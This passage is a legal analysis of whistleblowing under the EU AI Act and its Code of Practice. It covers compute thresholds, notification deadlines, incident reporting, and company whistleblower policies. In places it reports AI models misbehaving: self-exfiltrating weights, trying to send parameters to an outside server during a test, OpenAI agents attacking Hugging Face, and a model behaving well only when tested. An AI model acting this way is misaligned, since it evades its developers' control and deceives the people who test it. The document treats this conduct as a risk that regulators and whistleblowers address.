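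The AI Office's tool already follows several of the study's ten recommendations. It accepts anonymous reports and encrypts them, and the Directive now bans retaliation, as Beri and Baker want. But if half of AI insiders also raise their concern at work first, many employers will be able to guess who wrote a later anonymous report. The tool best protects the identity of people who report to the AI Office before raising the concern at work.

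Beri and Baker also recommend an advice service to help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. According to AIWI, the AI Office advises people on the reporting process and on whether its channel is the right one. A written opinion that a suspicion was reasonable would be much more valuable, because the engineer could show it to a court as evidence of reasonable grounds under Article 6 of the Directive.

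To make such programmes better known, the study suggests press releases and mandatory training. Article 9 of the Directive already requires companies with internal channels to give clear information about how to report externally, including to Union bodies where relevant. An AI company with 50 or more workers in the Union should therefore tell its staff about the AI Office's tool.

Beri and Baker use the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as a warning about staffing. It received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and by one estimate it has only 30 to 50 people to sort them. The AI Office's three readers would have the same workload if they received roughly 1,500 to 2,500 reports a year, which is unlikely because so few companies train general-purpose models. Sorting reports should therefore be manageable, and any staff shortage is more likely to slow the investigations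 that follow.

The clearest difference is that the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their tips bring in, while the AI Office pays nothing. At the SEC's rates, a €300 million fine would earn the reporter €30 million to €90 million. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI, where people may give up very lucrative careers. The 30 cases are weak evidence on this point, because only four of the whistleblowers used a procedure that could have paid them. The recommendation rests mainly on economic theory and a review of experiments, which found that rewards increase reporting but reached no clear answer on whether they weaken moral motives.

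The paper also calls for penalties high enough to outweigh the profit from breaking the law. A fine of 3% of turnover may be too low if skipping a safety measure lets a company release its model months before its rivals. Losing access to the European market would cost far more, so the power to restrict or withdraw a model may deter companies better than the fine.

Beri and Baker advise regulators to build trust by showing that reports lead to action. The AI Office must publish its decisions on binding commitments and breaches concerning AI systems, and these will help once it has made some. Its page for the Whistleblower Tool gives no figures on how many reports it has received or what happened to them. Publishing those totals each year would reveal nothing about individual reporters, and it would address the doubt about whether reporting leads to action, which at least 40% of the whistleblowers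 in the study had to overcome.

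## The duties on providers of the most capable models

Most reports about advanced models will have to be based on the duties in Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act. Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model duties on documentation, copyright and training data. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission under Article 52 and meet four safety duties in Article 55. The Digital Omnibus did not change any of these articles. In its German edition, the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026), the list of amendments goes straight from Article 50 to Article 56.

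Much of the detail about these duties comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so an engineer whose report agrees with them has good evidence of reasonable grounds for making it.

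### When a model crosses the threshold

For most models, classification under Article 51 turns on the threshold of 10^25 operations, which an engineer can often check with a short calculation.

For a typical large language model, training compute is about 6 × P × D. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model learns from. The 6 arises because each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model processes it, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the parameters. A model with 2 × 10^11 parameters and 10^13 training tokens therefore needs

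6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is 20% above the threshold. With 8 × 10^12 tokens, the same model would need 9.6 × 10^24 and stay just below it.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, an engineer can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak for 35 days, also perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

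Under the guidelines, the total includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as later fine-tuning. It also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model that the company distils into a smaller one. If the company in the second example uses another 5 × 10^23 operations to generate training data, its total rises to 1.01 × 10^25, and leaving the discarded samples out of a spreadsheet could hide this.

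The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A company that honestly estimated 0.95 × 10^25 floating-point operations before a training run that took 1.2 × 10^25 would be within that margin. An engineer whose own rough calculation comes out 10% higher than the company's does not have evidence of a breach. However, the company must also monitor its actual compute use during training. An engineer has evidence of a breach if they find a log showing 1.2 × 10^25 and a message from a manager telling colleagues to keep using the old estimate.

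Some very capable models, especially distilled ones, may stay below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 51, as worded, treats a model that matches the most advanced ones as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute. In later guidance, however, the European Commission does not expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model. An engineer who reports such a provider could reasonably rely on the Act's wording, but the AI Office would be unlikely to treat the provider as in breach. The report might still prompt the Commission to designate the model, and it can consider the model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding.

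A provider above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider cannot base this argument on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a filter reduces a risk without changing the model's classification. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, so an engineer can report a breach if managers stop safety testing because they have contested the classification.

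Companies that adapt another developer's model rarely take on these duties. Under the Commission's indicative threshold, they become providers of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, that is 4 × 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

### Notification within two weeks

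Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or the provider learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the compute before a large training run starts, because they plan such runs in advance. In the notification, the provider must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

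If managers approve a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations on 1 March 2027, for a model they intend to sell in the Union, they have until 15 March to notify the Commission. An email of 1 April saying that the company will notify at launch in September would show a breach. An engineer who has never heard of a notification has much weaker evidence, because under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies file notifications through a confidential platform that most staff would not see.

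The company would also not be in breach if it had planned a training run of 9.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, decided in May to extend it, and notified the Commission within two weeks of that decision.

The Act's recitals call for risk management and security throughout a model's "lifecycle", but the Act does not say when that lifecycle begins. The European Commission considers that it begins with the large pre-training run that gives the model its general abilities, which may follow smaller experimental runs. An engineer who finds unprotected copies of a half-trained model can therefore report them before the model is released, at least if the company plans to release it.

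### Models released before August 2025

Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring a model into compliance if they placed it on the market before 2 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 111(2) and added a fourth paragraph, but did not change Article 111(3). *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update published by the law firm Mayer Brown after the Omnibus, gives the same deadline.

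It can be hard to tell which models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever the versions are called. If a company released a model in May 2025 and launches a "new" one in December 2026 by giving the old one much more training, it is still the old model on the Commission's reading, and the later deadline applies. The Commission expressly accepts that this deadline may cover a version released now.

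An engineer who reports that the December release skipped its safety evaluation may therefore be reporting something that is not yet a breach. They should still be protected if they reasonably thought the model was new. But someone on the training team would find it harder to claim this than someone in sales, because the team knows which pre-training run the model came from.

A court might not accept the Commission's reading. Further training can greatly improve a model, and it would be odd if a company could add dangerous capabilities for two years without any duty to test for them, just because the model started from an old base. The Commission says it has chosen this approach "for now", to provide legal certainty. If the base came from a new pre-training run, however, the duties apply at once.

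The guidelines also relax what providers must eventually do for older models. A provider need not retrain an older model to undo past actions if this is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify these gaps. In September 2027, an engineer could report a company for concealing such a gap, but not simply because the gap exists.

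### Documentation, copyright and training data

Article 53 of the Act requires documentation, some of which concerns safety. Under Annex XI, the technical documentation for a model with systemic risk must describe in detail how the provider evaluated the model and what it found. If a manager removes a failed test from this documentation, it is incomplete even if the testing was good.

| Duty under Article 53 | An observation that would show a breach | An observation that would not |
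| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request | A manager deletes a failed safety test from the file on a model with systemic risk | The company refuses to publish the file |
| Give companies that build on the model the information they need | The documents for customers deny a serious limitation that the company knows about | The company withholds source code as a trade secret |
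| Have a policy to comply with EU copyright law | Staff switch off the filter that excludes websites whose owners have reserved their rights | The company trains on lawfully accessible pages whose owners have made no such reservation |
| Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content | The summary omits a very large collection of scraped videos | The summary does not list every article |

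Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. A company loses this exemption if it makes money from access to the model, for instance by charging businesses while letting academics use it free. An engineer at such a company could report the company for having no documentation, even though anyone can download the model.

### Evaluation and adversarial testing

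Article 55(1)(a) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model behave dangerously.

A company would probably break this duty if it tested a model without internet access or the ability to run code, then released it with both. The tests would have missed much of what users could make it do. A company that ran thorough adversarial tests but kept no record of them would also be in breach, because the Act requires documentation.

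A bad evaluation result is not itself a breach. If testers find that the model can help someone break into a hospital's network, the evaluation has worked as intended, and whether the engineer has a breach to report depends on what the company does about the finding. It is also not a breach if an outside evaluator uses a different method and reaches a different conclusion. The Commission plans to take into account that this field is still developing and that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent.

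### Assessing and mitigating systemic risks

Article 55(1)(b) sets out the broadest of the four duties. Providers must assess and reduce the systemic risks that their models may pose "at Union level". They must also examine the sources of those risks, which may lie in a model's development, placing on the market or use. The duty's scope depends on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which has three main conditions.

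The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If much smaller models already write scam emails as convincing as those from a company's new model, the company can argue that this risk is not specific to its model. The argument fails if the new model can run the whole fraud by itself, from finding victims to moving the money.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market. This includes physical danger, because foreseeable harm to public health or safety counts. Recital 110 mentions biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and problems controlling models that do not follow human intentions.

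Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses and products that build on the model. A flaw that lets users extract weapons instructions fits easily, because it can appear in every product that uses the model. A single disaster inside the developer's own data centre fits less obviously, but the definition requires only that the risk can spread, and recital 110 also mentions a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city.

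An employer might argue that "at Union level" excludes harm confined to one Member State. The recital's example of a city makes this reading unlikely, and an attack on one country's power grid could easily affect its neighbours. The phrase is more likely to exclude harm outside the Union. If a model seems likely to disrupt an election in Brazil but poses no similar danger in Europe, the engineer probably cannot rely on Article 55(1)(b). The phrase makes little difference for most of the most serious concerns, such as an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes its developer's control, because those dangers would cross the Union's borders.

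Suppose a company's assessment finds that its model gives substantial help with making a nerve agent, and managers release the model without adding any safeguard or recording a reason. An engineer who has seen the assessment can show a probable breach. If the company instead blocks these requests with a filter, the engineer's preference for retraining the model does not by itself show that the company broke the law.

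The duty continues after release. The guidelines call for continuous assessment, with more thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions. This is particularly important for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act rests on the tacit assumption that a model's risks remain fairly stable after deployment, which is a poor fit for agents that adapt as they work. They are right that a single assessment would be inadequate, but Article 55, as the Commission reads it, already requires more than one. If a company gives its model access to customers' bank accounts a year after release and does not reassess the risks, an engineer has a good argument that the company has broken this duty.

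The Commission has publicly connected the Act with losses of control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a journalist asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that providers had to get their advanced models "under control". His remark would help an engineer show that it was reasonable to treat such an incident as falling under the Act, although it is not a binding interpretation of Article 55.

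### Serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also inform national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

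The European Commission applies the same list to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches. These include the theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control. If thieves copy a model in May and managers decide in August to tell nobody, an engineer who knows can report a breach of the Act. The Act sets no reporting deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does.

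If a model tries during a test to send its parameters to an outside server but a firewall blocks it, this near miss is probably not a serious incident, because nothing has leaked and nobody has suffered harm. The company still has to consider the attempt when assessing systemic risks, so ignoring it could breach Article 55(1)(b).

The attack by two OpenAI models on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

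Whether a company must report such an attack depends partly on whether the models were on the market or were later versions of one that was. It also depends on what the Commission means by cybersecurity breaches "related to the model". The phrase most naturally describes attacks on the developer, but it could also cover attacks by the model. The Commission says it included these breaches because they may affect the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks as well as the duty of security, and an attack by the model is clearly relevant to the duty on systemic risks. An engineer who saw a company conceal a similar attack today would therefore have reasonable grounds to report it, even if a court later chose the narrower meaning.

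The duty to report serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c) applies even when an incident poses no systemic risk. One death can be a serious incident, even if the danger could never spread across the Union. An engineer who knows that a model has already caused serious harm should therefore cite this provision before trying to prove a wider risk.

### Cybersecurity

Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and the circumvention of safety measures, and lists physical access controls among the possible protections.

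If a company stores an unencrypted backup of its newest model with an outside firm and nobody records who opens it, an engineer who discovers this can report a breach. But a theft does not prove that the security was inadequate, because skilled attackers working for a foreign government may defeat very good defences. The company would then have to report the theft as a serious incident, but it might not have broken the security duty.

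If a company deliberately publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, that is not a security failure. An engineer who thinks the release is too dangerous would have to argue that the company did not properly assess or mitigate the resulting risks.

Developers of smaller models do not have this duty. The European Commission's page for complaints by downstream providers misleadingly lists cybersecurity and incident reporting among the duties of all providers of general-purpose models. An engineer at one of these developers who relied on that page would be wrong about the law, but could show the page to a court as evidence that the mistake was reasonable.

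### Precise and open duties

An engineer can easily prove a missed notification with the date on which the company knew its model would cross the threshold and evidence that it had not notified the Commission two weeks later. The duty to report serious incidents is less exact, because people can disagree about what is serious, but deciding to conceal a known theft is a clear enough breach. An engineer can usually tell whether a company has breached duties like these without judging how dangerous its model is.

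The Act's precise duties cover only what the legislature foresaw, but the open duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks can make new dangers reportable without any change to the Act. For example, no article mentions a model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then. The open duty can still cover this behaviour, because the behaviour makes every other safety test less reliable and could hide a serious danger. If a provider knows about the behaviour and does not investigate it, an engineer can report a failure to assess a source of systemic risk.

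But an engineer will find it harder to tell whether a company has broken an open-ended duty. Suppose tests show that a model's safeguards stop 60% of attempts to obtain weapons instructions, while the company's internal policy requires 95%. The managers release the model anyway and give no reason. The engineer then has strong grounds to believe the safeguards are inadequate, because the policy, though not law, shows what the company itself thought necessary.

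Now suppose the managers respond to the engineer's objection by ordering a second round of tests, improving the safeguards until they stop 95% of attempts, and adding monitoring for the rest. The engineer still thinks that one success in twenty is far too many. The employer will say that this is a professional disagreement, not information about a breach. The engineer can answer that the Directive protects reasonable beliefs, and that a view shared by several qualified colleagues is hard to call unreasonable. No court has decided how much disagreement is enough. The engineer would be in a much safer position if they could identify something the company had overlooked, such as a common attack method that neither round of tests included.

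It therefore helps to look for a breach of a precise duty as well as the open-ended one. An engineer who thinks a company's safeguards are too weak should also check whether it documented the tests and reported any serious incidents. The AI Office can still act on a missing record even if it accepts the company's judgement about the safeguards. The Commission's guidelines also help somewhat with the open-ended duty, since they call for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate" to the risks. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, the engineer can compare what it did with the Code's much more detailed commitments.

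## Whether departing from the Code of Practice is a breach

A company that departs from the Code of Practice has not necessarily committed a breach, because the Code is not law. It is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk, and sets out a detailed procedure for meeting the duties that Article 55 states briefly. An engineer can often tell whether a company has followed that procedure, even if they cannot prove that its safeguards are inadequate.

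### The procedure in the Safety and Security chapter

The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, contains ten commitments, each divided into measures. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess risks, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. It must approve this Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

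Next, the company identifies the model's systemic risks. It must consider a wide range of dangers, from major accidents to harm to public mental health, but it may conclude that some of them are not systemic. It has no such choice about the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model helps to bring about attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons easier to build.
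- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

This list helps the engineer whose manager cancelled the biological weapons tests, because a signatory has accepted that it must assess that risk.

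The company then analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how the harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. If no independent outside evaluator took part in the tests, the company must justify this to the AI Office.

After the analysis, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, and it must allow a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model or keep it off the market.

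Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report with its test results and its reasons for accepting the risks. The report is due by the day of release, but the company can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. For example, a company that notifies the Commission on 3 May 2027 and releases its model on 1 September would have to approve its Framework by 31 May and deliver the Model Report by 1 September, or by 22 September if it meets those conditions.

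### Deadlines for serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code sets fixed reporting periods instead, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. These periods also apply if the provider only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model was a cause.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
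| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

While an incident is unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Exceptional circumstances can excuse a late initial report.

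It is unclear whether serious incidents under Article 55 include cyberattacks by a model or only attacks on its developer. The Code's five-day limit, in the second row of the table, applies where the model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to the breach, which fits an attack by the model well. If a signatory's model breaks into another company's servers, an engineer has good reason to think the limit applies.

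Missing a deadline in the Code does not always infringe the Act. A company that reports a theft on the sixth day because it spent the fifth confirming the facts has departed from the Code, but few people would call the delay "undue". If it had waited six weeks, it would probably have breached Article 55 as well.

### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Many of these signatories may have no model with systemic risk. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the duties it covers.

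xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. For reports about Article 55, its staff are in the same position as staff at a company that signed the whole Code.

Meta declined to sign the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are also missing from the list of signatories, but that does not show they refused. Kroet (2025) counted some 26 companies among the first to sign, but a signatory may withdraw at any time, so an engineer should check the list before describing an employer as a signatory.

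### The argument from a departure to a breach

Suppose a signatory's Framework provides for cyber offence tests before every release, and the company releases a new model without running them. The case for treating this as a breach rests on Article 55(2) of the Act, which lets a provider rely on a code of practice to show that it meets its duties. A provider that does not adhere to a code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

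The company skipped the tests, so it cannot rely on the Code to prove that it evaluated this risk. If it has done nothing else that serves the same purpose, it has not evaluated the model properly, which is an unlawful omission under Article 55(1). If it has an adequate substitute but has not told the Commission, an engineer could still argue that it has failed to demonstrate its alternative under Article 55(2). This argument is weaker, because the Act sets no deadline for the demonstration and a company that misses one measure may still adhere to the Code as a whole.

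Because the Code is voluntary, departing from it is not in itself a breach of the Act. In its questions and answers on the Code, updated in July 2026, the European Commission states that the Code "does not impose obligations". Article 101 provides for fines for infringing the Act, not for breaking a commitment in the Code. An engineer who reports only that the company has violated Measure 3.2 has described a broken commitment, so the report should also name the duty in Article 55 that the measure serves.

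Signing the Code still affects how the Commission treats a provider. The Commission focuses on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and it warns that other providers may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under codes of practice into account when it sets a fine, and Bertuzzi reported a general expectation that signatories would receive smaller fines. If a company signs to obtain this treatment and secretly ignores the Code, the purpose limb of the Directive's definition of a breach might apply, because the company would be keeping up an appearance of compliance to gain an advantage meant for companies that follow the Code. No court has considered this argument.

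A more serious objection is that the Code describes one way to satisfy Article 55, and a company that departs from it may be complying in another way. For instance, the company might replace an outside evaluator with a stronger internal team, and Article 55 does not expressly require outside evaluators. The Code's own Measure 6.2 lets signatories deviate from many of the listed security measures if their alternatives achieve the same objectives, though they must justify those alternatives in the Model Report.

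An engineer will rarely know about every alternative measure, but the Directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach. It helps to ask what replaced the missing measure. If the manager who cancelled the cyber tests answers "nothing", the engineer has strong grounds. The grounds are much weaker if the manager points to last month's tests on a nearly identical version, because the Code lets signatories reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

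Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in the objectives of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". An employer could cite this to argue that the Code and the Act are separate, so a departure from the Code proves nothing. But the statement is more useful to the engineer, because it means a company can follow the whole Code and still infringe the Act.

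For example, Commitment 6 exempts a model from the Code's security measures if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Article 55 contains no such exemption. A thief would gain little from stealing an exempt model, so light protection might be "adequate", but an engineer who finds that the model has no protection at all could still reasonably report a breach.

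A departure is therefore only evidence of a breach. The closer the neglected measure is to the wording of Article 55, the stronger the evidence. Skipping an evaluation or concealing an incident is stronger evidence than sending the AI Office a copy of the Framework two days late. The think tank interface describes the Code as a guide to how the Commission will probably interpret the Act, which gives an engineer another reason to rely on the Code.

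Departures before 2 August 2026 need more care because the European Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith and would not reproach them for violating the Act. On another page, the Commission says only that it will "not necessarily" consider them to have broken their commitments. The promise did not suspend the Act's duties. An engineer who discovers an old departure should check whether it continues, because the AI Office is more likely to act on a current one.

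### A signatory that ignores its own Framework

Suppose a signatory tests whether its new model helps novices plan dangerous laboratory work. The company's Framework treats the biological risk as unacceptable without special safeguards if novices using the model complete more than 50% of the steps. They complete 62%, and the managers release the model without the safeguards.

This is the clearest case for a report. The company has broken Measure 4.2 and, by its own standard, has failed in its duty under Article 55(1)(b) to mitigate a systemic risk. The employer will struggle to call the matter a professional disagreement, because the engineer is applying the company's own limit.

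The AI Office can also check the engineer's report against documents it should already have. If the Model Report gives the true figure of 62%, the Office can compare it with the limit in the Framework. If the Model Report gives 42%, the engineer can reveal that this is false. If the company repeats the false figure in response to a formal request for information, the Commission could fine it for that as well.

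A true score of 45% might also be a problem. Under Measure 4.1, the safety margin must account for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. If the company's own testers think the result could be ten points too low, the real figure may be 55%. A company that only compares 45 with 50 before releasing the model has applied no margin.

Managers may instead change the Framework to avoid breaking it. The Code allows updates, but the company must record how and why it made each change, and the Framework must remain at least state of the art. If the company raises the limit from 50% to 70% a week after the test results arrive and records "improved clarity" as the reason, the engineer has good evidence that it changed the rule to fit the result.

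Smaller lapses are weaker evidence of a breach. A company that runs a routine automated test a week later than planned has also failed to follow its Framework, but it may still have assessed and mitigated the risk adequately.

### A signatory that follows a lax Framework

If the Framework had set the limit at 95% from the start, the company could release the model at 62% without breaking its own rule. The Code does not set an acceptable probability of disaster or a limit on how much a model may help with a weapon. Each company sets these limits itself, so two signatories could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions.

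The Code restricts this freedom by requiring that the tiers be appropriate and measurable, and that the company justify how they keep the risk acceptable. An engineer could report that the 95% limit has no justification, or that an internal study found serious danger at 40%. Without such evidence, the engineer would be reporting a disagreement about risk, which may not be information about a breach.

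Other companies' Frameworks can provide some evidence. The Code's glossary defines best practice by what providers of these models accept, and defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. If every major competitor requires extra safeguards at around 50%, a limit of 95% is hard to defend. But this comparison fails if the whole industry is lax.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assesses nine AI companies, found in July that published frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. If the Framework xAI gave the AI Office has the same gap, it is hard to see how xAI can satisfy Measure 4.2. However, the Index relied on public documents and companies' survey answers, and xAI did not answer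 the 2026 survey.

A company does not depart from the Code merely because it has published no Framework. The same assessment found no published Framework from Mistral, another signatory. The Code requires signatories to publish a summary only if and insofar as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office receives the full document either way.

### A company that never signed

Meta did not sign the Code, so an engineer there cannot accuse the company of breaking a commitment to follow it. But Article 55 applies to Meta's models with systemic risk just as it does to those of signatories, and Meta has to show the European Commission how it complies. The Commission suggests that non-signatories carry out a gap analysis, which compares their measures with those in the Code.

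If a company has not signed the Code, the most useful evidence is what it told the AI Office. According to the European Commission's guidance for providers, non-signatories submit reports on how they intend to comply. If Meta has named its own Advanced AI Scaling Framework as its means of compliance and then ignores it, an engineer there can make almost the same argument as an engineer at a signatory. If Meta has submitted nothing, that may itself breach Article 55(2).

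Signatories can also make such comparisons easier. In July, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work follows the Code. An OpenAI engineer who sees something different in practice can quote the company's account.

### Measure 8.3 and the promise not to retaliate

Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code lists seven example indicators of such a culture, including that staff are free to challenge decisions and that the company acts on internal reports. Two concern whistleblowers directly. One is that the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it readily available, for instance by publishing it. The other is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information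 about systemic risks, if those people have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

The second indicator is broader than the Directive in that the information need not concern a breach. It would cover an engineer who tells the AI Office that a model is dangerous even if the company has followed every rule. It may also cover people who disclose information publicly, because the Code refers to a person "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities, and it is unclear whether the reference to authorities limits "publishing".

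However, these are only examples, joined by "and/or". The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists protections for whistleblowers among the things signatories must ensure, which overstates the text. A company could argue that it promotes a healthy risk culture in other ways. That argument would sound weak if the company had just dismissed an engineer for speaking to the AI Office, but the engineer could not sue on Measure 8.3 alone.

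The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, was firmer than the final text. It contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks. Signatories would also have told workers at least once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such information, if one existed. The final text covers "any person" and names forms of retaliation such as demotion and negative evaluations, but it includes non-retaliation only as an example, not as a separate commitment.

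Signatories make a stronger promise to outside evaluators than to employees. Under Measure 3.5, they will not retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who are given access after release, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure. An employee who finds the same fault has only the example in Measure 8.3 and whatever protection the law provides.

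According to one of the Code's recitals, Measure 8.3, on healthy risk culture, does not affect obligations under the Whistleblower Directive, national laws or Article 87 of the AI Act. A signatory therefore cannot defend an unlawful dismissal by showing that it has a healthy risk culture.

The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter considered the existing legal protection too limited. In a statement issued with the final Code, they recommended that the AI Office set up its own whistleblower channel. The channel would accept anonymous reports and give people the same rights as national external channels do, including clear response times, options for public disclosure and clarity about trade secrets. The Whistleblower Tool, which opened four months later, meets the requests for anonymity and response times but does not resolve the doubt about public disclosure.

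### Which companies have published their policies

A published whistleblowing policy lets staff and outsiders see what a company promises before anyone has to rely on it. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI had published its full policy, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published only fragments. By January 2026, Anthropic had released a policy, which concerns failures to comply with its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

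The table compares these companies with others in the July 2026 index. The scores, out of 10, are averages over 29 features such as confidentiality and protection for reports about AI safety. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | Signed the safety chapter | Whistleblowing policy public in July 2026 | Score, late 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
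| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | No, only Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | No | Only related documents | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | Yes | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not assessed | 0.5 |
| Alibaba | No | No, only a code of ethics | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
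| Z.ai | No | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Three of the five signatories in the table had not published a policy a year after the Code appeared. They may still be following Measure 8.3, because a company can make a policy readily available to its workers without publishing it. Mistral, for example, says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel.

The scores are a rough guide. A company gets zero for any feature the assessors found no information about, so a low score may reflect secrecy as well as weak protection. Google DeepMind's score is based on its survey answers, and the public cannot read the policy. Assessors also disagree. The index gives OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts this among the strengths of the company's 2024 policy.

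OpenAI expanded its policy from 3 pages to 13 in January 2026. According to AIWI, the new version makes AI safety concerns a separate category, commits OpenAI to acknowledging reports within two business days, and describes the right to report externally in the EU. AIWI found that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of 13 recommendations. The policy still offered no appeal and did not make clear how independent the investigators are from management.

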